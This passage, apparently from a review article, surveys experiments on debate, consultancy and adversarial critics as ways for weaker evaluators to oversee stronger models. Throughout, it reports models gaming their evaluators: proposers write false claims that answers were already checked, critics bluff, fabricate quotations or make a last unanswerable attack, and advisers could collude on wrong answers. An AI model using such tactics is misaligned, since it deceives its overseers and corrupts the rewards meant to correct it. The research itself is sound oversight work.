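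The evidence for the second condition is weaker than it looks in the table. On the three pairings that improved, the evaluator's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's. The Opus critic endorsed about 51% of wrong grids, and the evaluator then approved 49%. An evaluator who checked each critique should sometimes have caught the critic's errors and scored higher than the critic. Mostly copying the critic's verdicts would produce much the same figures. In that case, the first condition follows almost automatically, because copying helps only when the critic is the better classifier. Also, no person double-checked the AI reviewer's ratings.

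The experiments also covered only five pairings, and in each one the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the data can't separate their effects. The data also can't rule out that more capable models simply do better. Elasky and colleagues call the pattern a well-supported hypothesis within their own experiments. They recommend testing for both conditions on a small sample with known answers before using a critic to assign rewards.

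An answer key can also be wrong. In earlier debates on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, evaluators appeared to approve 90% of wrong programs, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced much of this to errors in the benchmark. One task described a range of dates as including both ends, which gives ten dates from 1 to 10 January, but its tests accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the evaluator approved them, but the tests marked them wrong.

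A more basic objection is that this critic was free to agree with the proposer. The instructions for the programming tasks described a collaborative review in which both models could win, and the critic would lose if it objected to a program that the evaluator judged correct. That makes it more like an additional grader than the critic in the 2018 proposal, which gains from any rejection. The experiment also involved no training, so neither the proposer nor the critic could learn what the evaluator tends to miss. It shows how much a cooperative critic can lower f before anyone optimises against the evaluator.

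### An opponent that has to prove its point

*RLAC* (reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic; Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic to oppose the proposer but did not reward it for invented flaws. The critic names one specific thing that is probably wrong with an answer, and an outside validator checks only that. If the flaw is real, the critic gets 1 and the proposer gets 0; otherwise the scores are reversed.

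The idea is that an answer is fully correct only if it passes every relevant check. If R(q, x, c) is 1 when answer x to question q passes check c, and 0 when it fails, then

correct(q, x) = minimum over all checks c of R(q, x, c)

Nobody can run every possible check on a program, but a good critic makes this unnecessary by identifying one that fails. An exact validator rejects every invented flaw, so a correct answer always earns reward and t is 1. A wrong answer earns reward only when the critic fails to name a real flaw, so f depends entirely on the critic's ability to find flaws.

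In one experiment, the proposer wrote eight-sentence biographies and the critic picked out a doubtful fact, which the validator compared with Wikipedia. With Qwen3-8B as the proposer, this training raised the share of correct facts from 65% to 89%. Training that checked every fact reached 87% and needed almost six times as many checks. Training against a fixed reward model reached 72%.

In programming, the critic proposed test cases. RLAC raised the average score across several benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2 for one model and from 55.1 to 56.6 for another. Reinforcement learning on the dataset's own tests reached 52.3 and 55.9, so RLAC did only slightly better, though it used far fewer training problems.

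Wu and colleagues then removed parts of the system. When the validator's verdicts were random, the share of correct facts was slightly lower than for the untrained model. So without a reliable check, the contest between the two models did not improve the proposer's factual accuracy.

They also froze the critic while the proposer kept training. In the programming experiment, the share of the critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42% to 34%. Better programs don't fully explain the drop, since a critic that kept training stayed above 39% against a proposer that improved more. The frozen critic kept suggesting variations on the same tests, and the proposer learned to get past them. In the toy model, this corresponds to f rising again during training after the critic has lowered it.

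With biographies, the proposer trained against the frozen critic avoided objections by writing less. It averaged 17.8 correct facts per biography, down from 19.6 before training, while the proposer trained against the critic that kept learning reached 21.6. The share of facts that were correct was still slightly higher with the frozen critic, at 82.5% compared with 81.7%. The validator could confirm that a stated fact was false, but it could not penalise omissions.

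## Debate and consultancy before a fixed evaluator

Training changes the models, so it can be hard to tell how much of a result comes from the protocol. Many experiments avoid this by keeping the evaluator fixed and not training any model on its verdicts. They change only what the evaluator sees and measure how often it judges correctly.

### Choosing six pixels

Irving and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments in 2018, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small image classifier to recognise a digit from six of its inked pixels, picked at random, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time. They did not train the classifier any further.

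Next, two players who could see the whole digit chose the pixels. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing a pixel until each had shown three. The classifier then picked whichever claim it rated more likely. Neither player could misreport a pixel, but the dishonest one could pick misleading pixels. Both players were search programs with full access to the classifier, and each tried 10,000 continuations before every move.

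Accuracy rose to 88.9%. The comparison seems fair even though the classifier now had to choose between two digits instead of ten. The honest player had to beat the best of the nine possible lies, and naming the right digit out of ten also means ranking it above the nine others.

The honest player had an advantage because it could choose different pixels to rebut each lie. If the opponent claimed that a 6 was a 5, it could show ink at the lower left, where a 5 usually has none. This works only if the liar commits to a claim in advance. Accuracy was 74.4% without commitment, when the classifier could answer with any of the ten digits and any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar. Commitment mattered even more with four pixels. Accuracy was then 48.2% on random pixels, 59.7% in a debate without commitment and 85.2% in a debate with it. In the prime-counting debate, Alice's claimed total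 commits her in the same way.

When a lie still worked, the liar had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this is because players could reveal only inked pixels. The honest player could have refuted an 8 by showing an empty spot where an 8 has ink, but the rules didn't allow it.

### Stories the evaluator can't read

Later experiments used stories instead of pictures. They took questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of several thousand words, and kept two options for each, the right answer and a tempting wrong one.

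The first attempts found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid experienced writers to argue for one of two answers and support it with one to three short quotations. Online workers then had 90 seconds to read and choose, with the full passage on screen. They did best when they saw the quotations without the arguments, and worst when they saw only the passage.

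The writers had worked separately, so neither argument answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges five minutes. Judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the passage and quotations, and 72.2% when they also had both rounds of argument, not a significant difference. Neither study included consultancy. These judges could look things up in the story, and reading the arguments may have taken time away from that.

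*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* hid the story from the judge, who saw only the arguments and short quotations that the software certified as genuine. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, acted as both debaters and judges. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation, and a consultant had twice as much. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

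In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid the story but had language models argue. The debates ran for three rounds, with at most 900 words in total, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. In both studies, consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

| Who argued, and who judged | Judge without help | Consultancy | Debate |
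|---|---|---|---|
| People, judged by people (2023) | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4, judged by people (2023) | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, judged by people (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, judged by a model (2024) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In the second row, debate had no advantage, apparently because GPT-4 was poor at deceiving the judge. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. As a debater, GPT-4 also quoted much less of the story than people did and often reused quotations.

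In the human consultancies, 52% of the judges' mistakes involved a failure to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. Consultancy also left judges too confident. Their score was log₂ of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates but −1.24 in human consultancies, which is worse than the −1 they would have scored by answering 50% without speaking to the consultant.

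The difference in accuracy between the 154 debates and the 96 consultancies was only just significant (p = 0.04). The researchers also added consultancy four months after the debates began, so the comparison wasn't fully controlled.

Khan and colleagues found a larger gap with model judges. They also varied how persuasive the arguments were, for example by having the models write up to 16 versions and keeping the one rated most convincing by another model that couldn't see the story. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. The selection helped debaters most when they defended the right answer, and consultants most when they defended the wrong one. This is probably the most encouraging result here for training models on debate verdicts, although picking the best of 16 drafts is a much weaker test than training.

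The human judges' 88% accuracy is close to the 89% or more that Khan and colleagues expected from people who could read the whole story. However, both studies depended on certified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer is right.

### When the evaluator lacks skill instead of information

Someone who can't judge a long proof usually has the whole proof but lacks the skill to assess it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, studied both gaps in skill and gaps in information, using nine tasks. In three of them, only the debaters and consultants could read an article that contained the answer. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge had the same material as they did. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the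 debaters and consultants, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. Debate's advantage over a judge answering alone was much less consistent. When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but letting the judge read the article helped more. On text questions with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 gained from debate (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro had no clear gain, and both Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better alone. Three rounds of debate were no better than one.

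The hidden-passage experiments therefore partly measure how well debate makes up for a handicap the researchers imposed. A genuine quotation gives the judge a fact she could not otherwise get, whereas in a logic problem she already has all the facts and each argument is one more thing to check. Kenton and colleagues suspect that training also matters, because the models have had more practice at answering questions than at judging debates. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic can still help when nothing is hidden, if it judges answers better than the evaluator does.

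### Is consultancy a fair model of preference-based RL?

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. A consultant assigned to defend a wrong answer shows how much a model could mislead the judge if it had learned only to sound right. Assigning the wrong answer half the time also gives the judge the same even odds as in a debate, although the researchers acknowledge that a model trained with RLHF may be right more than half the time.

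Critics reply that RLHF doesn't make a model defend an answer it would reject. In 2024, Fabien Roger proposed open consultancy, in which the model chooses its own answer and argues for it. Elasky and colleagues adopted open consultancy as their baseline because they consider ordinary consultancy artificially weak.

The choice has a large effect on accuracy. If the consultant defends the right answer in a share a of cases, then

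judge's accuracy = a·t + (1 − a)·(1 − f)

In the human consultancies, f was 0.40, and the overall accuracy of 74% implies that t was about 0.88. If the consultants had chosen their own answers and been right 90% of the time, the judges' accuracy with the same t and f would have been 85%. This is slightly higher than in the human debates, although the judges would have been just as easy to fool.

For training, however, the gap t − f matters more than accuracy. When a is one half, the formula can be rearranged to

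t − f = 2 × accuracy − 1

This gives a gap of 0.48 for the human consultancies and 0.68 for the human debates. There is a good case for assigning sides evenly, because the gap can then be calculated directly from accuracy. In open consultancy, accuracy can be high even when the gap is zero. If a consultant is right 90% of the time, a judge who always believes it will be too, but her approval gives the consultant no reason to be right.

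The drawback of assigning sides is that it measures f on wrong answers the model didn't choose. Kenton and colleagues reanalysed their transcripts to examine this, keeping only those in which the consultant was assigned the answer it would have given by itself. The consultant's own answers were right on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images. They constructed open debates the same way, with one debater defending its own answer and the opponent taking the other side.

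With a hidden article, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate, as the critics would expect. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, and weaker judges did better in consultancy. But in debate, judges were much less likely to accept the model's answer when it was wrong (f) and only somewhat less likely to accept it when it was right (t). That could easily make debate better for training, even where it lowers accuracy. However, the judges' verdicts came from the original experiment, where consultants were right only half the time. A judge who knew that the consultant was usually right would probably have trusted it more.

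Judges were also worse at spotting a wrong answer when the consultant had picked it than when the researchers had assigned it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because models choose wrong answers on harder questions. This result, like GPT-4's unconvincing lies, is a reason to doubt that assigned consultancy is the worst case, at least for models trained to be honest. Assigned consultancy may be a better model of the worst case for a future system that can lie as well as a university debater.

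Critics also helped some of the evaluators in Elasky and colleagues' open consultancies, so the advantage of a second speaker doesn't depend entirely on a consultant being forced to lie.

Consultancy also differs from debate in presenting only one side. In the *double consultancy* baseline, the judge reads a consultant's argument for each answer, but the two consultants never respond to each other. This separates the effect of seeing both sides from the effect of rebuttal. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), whose debaters trained against copies of themselves, reports the following judge accuracies.

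| Questions | One consultant | Two consultants | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Debate scored nine points higher than a single consultant on both sets of questions. Adding a second consultant closed nearly all of that gap on easy questions and more than half of it on hard ones. Most of the benefit seems to come from hearing the case for both answers, which fits the finding that extra rounds of debate add little.

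### Advisers who can change their minds

A debater with an assigned side can't concede, even after seeing that the other side is right. In July 2026, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, proposed a protocol that allows it:

1. Two strong models answer a question independently. The experiment keeps only questions on which they disagree and exactly one is right.
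2. Each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the particular premise or step on which they disagree.
3. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or have taken five turns.
4. A much weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

The experiment used expert-level questions, two weak judges and two pairs of advisers. On average, the judges were right 19.6% of the time without help, 49.2% after a debate, 57.0% with two independent consultants and 62.1% with the new protocol. Debate did slightly worse than choosing at random between the advisers' two answers, which would have been right half the time.

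But the judges contributed very little to the result. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. On these questions t and f were both close to 1, so the verdict depended almost entirely on the advisers' answer. The stronger adviser in each pair was right 64.6% of the time alone, so a judge who always followed it would have done slightly better.

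Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest, in which case this may be a good way to combine their knowledge. But it would make a poor reward for training them, because two models could earn approval by agreeing on a wrong answer, and no one would be left to object. The researchers call such cases "agreement traps".

The benefit also varied with the models. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking as advisers, collaboration led to 67.6% accuracy, compared with 54.6% for two independent consultants. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the independent consultants did better, at 59.3% compared with 56.5% for collaboration. When this second pair advised stronger judges, debate did slightly better than collaboration.

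### Spot checks on a single adviser

Someone who consults a single chatbot has no opponent to point out its errors. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) worked out when she can still rely on a claim she accepts. She needs checks that have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the chatbot says. Other questions may help her decide what to check, but the answers don't count as evidence, however convincing they sound.

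In their main example, a chatbot claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. She draws one at random, asks the chatbot for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If there are J requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, she draws a broken one with probability at least 1/J. She can also make mistakes, so let c be the lowest probability that she carries out a check correctly. A bad schedule then passes each check with probability at most

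p = 1 − c/J

and passes n checks in a row with probability at most pⁿ. She rejects the schedule at the first failed check and accepts it once pⁿ is small enough, for example 5%. This limit on f holds for any chatbot, including one that adapts its answers to her questions.

Each extra check also gives her another chance to reject a good schedule by mistake. If the chatbot always supplies the right entries, she accepts a good schedule with probability at least cⁿ. With 100 requirements and c = 0.9, she needs 332 checks to bring the limit on f down to 5%, and cⁿ is then practically zero. She would do better to go through the whole list twice, which takes 200 checks and misses a conflict at most 1% of the time.

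Random checks are more useful when a false claim is wrong in many places, or when a test can make a single error show up often. Zhang and colleagues give the example of multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers). A quick randomised test catches a wrong product at least half the time, wherever the error is. With the reliability they assume for a human checker, five such tests limit f to 3.3% and guarantee a t of at least 91%. Doing the whole multiplication by hand would be an exact check if she made no mistakes, but it is so long that the risk of mistakes raises the limit on f to 6.2%. These reliability figures are assumptions, and nobody has tested the protocol with people.

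Most chatbot advice doesn't come with a test like this. Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one model questioned another about an answer the second had chosen, with no guaranteed checks. This is essentially open consultancy. The table shows how often the questioner accepted the first answer unchanged.

| Adviser / questioner | Questions | Right answers accepted (t) | Wrong answers accepted (f) |
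|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 67% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam (harder, many subjects) | 25% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 74% | 37% |

On the harder questions, Haiku was slightly more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one, so its approval would have been useless as a reward. On the same questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better at telling GPT-5.5's right answers from its wrong ones, but it still accepted more than a third of the wrong ones.

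The researchers also told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer on every GPQA question. Haiku accepted 6% of these answers, or 9% when Sonnet was also told that it was dealing with a smaller model. Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's own mistakes, though there were only 47 of them and they probably fell on harder questions. Still, a test that relied on assigned wrong answers would have made Haiku look harder to fool than it was.

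## Debate as a training reward

An evaluator who judges debates well at first may judge them less well once the debaters have learned from her verdicts. Experiments that never train the debaters can't test for this.

In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first clear gain from training on debate verdicts. Copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model argued about stories that the evaluator couldn't read. Whenever the model in training had to speak, it wrote two speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. The evaluator, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, assigned a confidence level to each side. A variant of DPO made the model more likely to give the speech that had led to higher confidence in its side.

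The evaluator was right 4 percentage points more often with the trained debaters, who had learned to quote almost twice as much of the story. Similar training for consultants raised the evaluator's agreement with them from 36% to 50% but didn't make its verdicts more accurate. The debaters' success also carried over to another evaluator, GPT-4o, much better than the consultants' did, so the consultants had probably learned the quirks of the original evaluator.

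However, the researchers told each debater which answer to defend, so the experiment could show that training improved the arguments, but not that it would lead a model to give better answers of its own.

### Three versions of the same training

At Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues let the proposer choose its answers and measured whether those answers improved. They used competition mathematics problems with known answers, and the same starting model and evaluator in every run. They varied how much of an exchange the evaluator read.

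| Version | What the evaluator reads | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | The question and the proposer's solution | r for the proposer |
| AB | The same, plus a critique | r for the proposer, 1 − r for the critic |
| ABA | The same, plus the proposer's reply | r for the solution and the reply, 1 − r for the critique |
| Answer key | No evaluator | 1 for a correct final answer, 0 for a wrong one |

Here r is the share of the evaluator's eight votes that go to the proposer. The evaluator votes on whether the final answer is correct, not on whether the reasoning is sound. The answer-key runs show roughly how well the model could do with a perfect reward. In the other versions, the researchers used the key only to measure results.

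The model being trained was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the evaluator was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The evaluator alone solved 66.7% of the test problems. The proposer started slightly below this level but soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model judged a stronger one.

The same model played both proposer and critic, with different instructions. In AB, about half of each batch trained it to solve problems and the other half to criticise solutions. It could reason in private at any length in either role, but a critique or reply had to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Going over the limit reduced the reward in proportion to the excess. Solutions had no word limit.

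After training, a developer would keep only the proposer's first answer from the debate. Kenton and colleagues therefore compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as hard as possible. They would even accept a critic that lies, as long as the proposer's first answers are correct.

### Measuring the evaluator with one number

To follow the evaluator's reliability during training, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

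MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the evaluator approves, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it approves, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. The MCC is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to correctness.

The MCC is closely related to the gap between the two approval rates. If a is the proposer's accuracy and p the overall approval rate, the formula becomes

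MCC = (t − f) · √(a(1 − a) / (p(1 − p)))

With the toy values a = 0.6, t = 0.9 and f = 0.4, the MCC is 0.53. If the proposer learns to make wrong answers more convincing and f rises to 0.8, the MCC falls to 0.14.

Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC as reward hacking, but the MCC can also change when the proposer improves and the evaluator doesn't. If t and f stay at 0.9 and 0.4 while the proposer's accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.75, the MCC falls from 0.53 to 0.52. This drop is small, so a steep decline over this range of accuracy would still mean that the evaluator was getting worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

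### What the critique changed

In version A, the proposer's accuracy rose and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The evaluator's MCC declined steadily. In version AB, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| A | 72.6% |
| AB | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

To put the gain in proportion, the researchers calculated how much of the distance between A and answer-key training the critique recovered. With one more decimal place, this is

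(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The figure is uncertain, partly because the 4.67-point distance depends on a single answer-key run, whereas A had three runs and AB had four. The critique would have recovered about 66% of the distance if the answer-key peak were at the bottom of its 95% interval, and about 23% if the AB peak were at the bottom of its own. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

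The difference after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer needs an answer key to know when to stop A at its peak. Without one, the developer would see only a rising reward.

Slower training might also explain AB's stability, by postponing the hacking. AB's learning rate was a quarter of A's, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Slower training explains AB's higher peak less convincingly, since A also passed through an early stage with little training, although a lower learning rate can sometimes help by itself. A run of A with AB's learning rate and the same number of updates to the solutions would help settle this.

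A problem from a late stage of version A shows what the evaluator was approving. During the day, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch, a colleague learns that letter 8 is finished. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary could type any letters that remain.

The proposer reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either finished or still on the pile, and that letter 9 comes next, so it counted 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after she has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities, and summing over every possible pile gives 704. The evaluator repeated the proposer's reasoning and approved 128.

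The solution also contained many claims that the answer was right, some written as if other participants had already checked it. About 90% of the proposer's solutions contained such claims by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the evaluator's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In AB, the proposer no longer made such claims late in training, though it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

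### When the evaluator can barely solve the problems

Kenton and colleagues expected debate to help most when the evaluator was weak. To test this, they turned off the evaluator's private reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. With this weakened evaluator, ABA kept the MCC most stable, followed by AB and then A, and accuracy followed the same order. ABA with the weakened evaluator was nearly as accurate as AB with the normal one.

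Preliminary runs with the normal evaluator showed no benefit from the extra reply. Elasky and colleagues found that their untrained debaters gained almost nothing from replies, but left open whether replies would help during training. The result with the weakened evaluator suggests that they can. But the training was again diluted, because only about a third of the ABA updates went to the proposer's first solution.

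In AB with the weakened evaluator, the critic mostly bluffed, made up quotations and used emphatic formatting. In ABA, the proposer's replies also became more aggressive. The evaluator still focused more on the mathematics than it did without the replies, and the proposer's first solutions were better.

The researchers also told the proposer to give convincing wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, presumably because it was easier to win by solving the problem than by defending a mistake. Peak accuracy stayed roughly the same even when they told both players to mislead the weakened evaluator, but the evaluator's verdicts became worse.

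This is a fairly mild test, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because an instruction is easier to unlearn than a tendency from earlier training. Two players already inclined to deceive the evaluator might also cooperate with each other. Kenton and colleagues rely on starting with models that don't collude and on competition for reward to keep them from learning to collude.

### Comparing two answers made things worse

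Kenton and colleagues tested whether an evaluator is harder to fool when she sees two solutions side by side. The solution she preferred received a reward of 1 and the other received 0. The proposer hacked these pairwise preferences faster than it hacked ratings of single solutions. It seems reasonable to expect the opposite, since a correct solution might expose the mistake in a wrong one.

They explain that the evaluator chose partly on grounds other than correctness. This is a serious problem when solutions are compared in pairs, because often both are right or both are wrong. If 73% of solutions are correct and two attempts are independent, both are right 53% of the time and both are wrong 7% of the time. So in about 60% of pairs, correctness of the final answer can't determine the winner, but one solution still gets all the reward. Such pairs are even more common in practice, because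 real attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. When solutions are rated individually, two correct ones can both earn full marks.

This preliminary experiment covered one kind of task, and pairwise preferences may work better where answers differ gradually in quality. Requiring the proposer to write short numbered steps also failed to help the evaluator. The proposer's accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in ordinary version A, perhaps because formatting took effort that the model needed for the mathematics.

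Training on only 20% of the problems sped up the hacking. The reward from an evaluator carried over to new problems better than the reward from an answer key did. An evaluator's weaknesses may be much the same on every problem, whereas each problem calls for somewhat different mathematics. If so, a few problems on which persuasion works could teach a model habits it uses everywhere.

### A better proposer with a misled evaluator

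Another team trained debaters on competition mathematics at about the same time. According to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge. The critic learned to make harsh, spurious objections to every solution, and the evaluator rejected more and more correct ones. In a longer version of the protocol, the critic first agreed with the proposer, then attacked in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

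The proposer's answers still improved. With a weak evaluator, the proposer's final accuracy was between that of a model trained on the evaluator's verdicts without a critic and that of a model trained with an answer key. This comparison used a single random seed, and the protocols did not clearly differ with a stronger evaluator.

Training can favour correct answers even when the evaluator becomes less accurate, as long as the probability that it accepts a correct answer (t) stays above the probability that it accepts a wrong one (f). Suppose a critic's constant attacks lower t from 0.9 to 0.3 and f from 0.4 to 0.1. If 60% of answers are correct, the evaluator's accuracy falls from 78% to 54% and its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) from 0.53 to 0.24, but a correct answer still earns 0.2 more reward on average than a wrong one. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate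 training, makes the same point about its own experiments and notes that an imperfect reward model can also improve a policy.

This works only up to a point. If the critic became so effective that the evaluator approved only 2% of correct answers, a correct answer would have only a 15% chance of winning at least one of the eight votes, even if the votes were independent. Most attempts at a problem would receive no reward, whether right or wrong, and the algorithm would have little to learn from.

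This may be what happened in the early experiments of Kenton and colleagues, which had no word limits. The critics wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues found the same tendency to hack the evaluator as the other team did, but restrained it with word limits, so the two teams' main results contradict each other less than the headlines suggest.

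The two experiments also differed in difficulty. Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team's model could already solve most of its problems and judge most of the solutions, which is probably why that team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues' own model had room to improve at both solving and criticising.

### The advantage of speaking after the answer

In AB, the proposer must commit to a solution without knowing what the critic will say. The critic can then read it and look for the objection most likely to work. Suppose each of 20 possible objections has an independent 5% chance of persuading the evaluator to reject a particular correct solution. The chance that at least one would work is then 64%, and a well-trained critic may learn to pick it, so the proposer would have to guard against all 20 in advance.

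In the 2018 theory, this order of play does no harm because the evaluator accepts a correct answer whatever the critic says, but it favours the critic when the evaluator is fallible. Kenton and colleagues see some benefit in this, because it forces the proposer to write an exceptionally convincing solution. But it may also reward critics for finding weaknesses in the evaluator instead of in the solution.

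Letting the proposer speak last only shifts the advantage from the critic to the proposer. Alternatively, both sides could write their final statements at the same time, or the critic could be penalised when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious. But a penalty brings back the original difficulty, because someone has to judge which objections are spurious.

Evaluators can also favour a speaker just because of their position in the transcript. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first but only 41% when it spoke second. Assuming the judges always picked a side, they chose the first speaker 59% of the time even when that speaker was wrong. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (2025) found the opposite bias in an AI judge, which favoured the second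 debater whichever models were arguing. Randomising the order can balance out this bias when both sides make the same kind of speech, but not in AB, where a critique has to follow the solution it criticises.

### What a word limit costs

Some substantial objections fit within a 100-word limit. In one problem from the AB runs, three positive numbers multiply to 1, and their sum plus the sum of their reciprocals is 8. The task is to find the smallest possible product of those two sums. The proposer answered about 15.86, below the true minimum of about 15.97. The critic objected that the three numbers would have to be the roots of a cubic equation that has only one real root, so no such numbers exist. The evaluator agreed and rejected the answer.

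An error that depends on several earlier steps may take much longer to explain. If the explanation exceeds the word limit, the critic has to leave part of it out, and the evaluator might approve a wrong answer that a fuller critique would have exposed. In the toy model, the limit protects t from long, spurious attacks but may leave f higher than it needs to be.

On competition mathematics, Kenton and colleagues found similar peak accuracy with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, though the proposer's accuracy remained stable. A critique of a long research report or a large program might need far more space, and they found no way to give the critic that space without letting it hack the evaluator.

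Changing the critic's instructions made little difference. One version told it to be honest and confirm correct solutions, and another told it to make the strongest case against them. Early in training, the critic often conceded. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same way under both instructions, pointing out skipped steps or quibbling over the wording of the problem. The reward of 1 − r gives no credit for agreeing with a correct solution, so the instruction to be honest gradually lost its effect during training.

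### Choosing from many samples instead of training

Because training runs are expensive and have many settings that could affect the result, Arcadia Alignment imitated training by choosing among many samples. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. Each question took over 52,000 model calls and cost about $500. A weaker model then read each exchange, and the probability it gave to "yes" became the proposer's score.

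To imitate a more strongly trained proposer, the researchers calculated what would happen if it drew n solutions from the pool and kept the one with the highest score. If a solution ranks k-th from the bottom in a pool of N, the chance of choosing it is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the highest-scoring one has a 2% chance of being chosen when n = 1, 18% when n = 10 and 33% when n = 20. The critic likewise kept the critique that lowered the proposer's score the most. The researchers could therefore strengthen either player separately by raising its n, and measure how often the chosen solution was correct.

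The main experiment covered 28 questions from three sources. Choosing the solutions that the evaluator rated highest lowered accuracy on programming problems but raised it by about 20 points on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles. Adding a critique generally improved accuracy. It also reduced the evaluator's approval on the programming problems and formal proofs, as one would expect if the evaluator accepted fewer wrong answers.

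A reply from the proposer helped on the programming problems and the puzzles. On formal proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, the reply lowered accuracy and raised approval. The researchers don't establish why. One possibility is that a Lean proof can fail over a detail such as the exact form of a library theorem, and an evaluator who can't run the software may believe the proposer when it confidently says the detail is right. Giving the proposer more room to think before answering worked better on these proofs than debate did.

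Making the critic stronger had almost no effect on average accuracy, but the effect varied between questions. In one programming problem, a random walk starts at the centre of a star-shaped network, and the program must calculate the expected number of steps to visit every point. With two arms of length one, the program's formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6 and found no error in this case, and the evaluator gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique gave 4 as the correct answer, and the evaluator's estimate fell to zero.

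The program was wrong, but so was the critique. The correct answer is 5, because the first step always reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. Arcadia Alignment counts this as a case where a stronger critic helped, and the critic did help with the proposer's reward. But a made-up number might have been just as persuasive against a correct program.

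### Whether the critic has to learn

These results seem to conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues, who found in preliminary runs that a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and sometimes did worse. They concluded that training the critic alongside the proposer was essential, whereas Arcadia Alignment got most of the benefit from a critic that only followed instructions.

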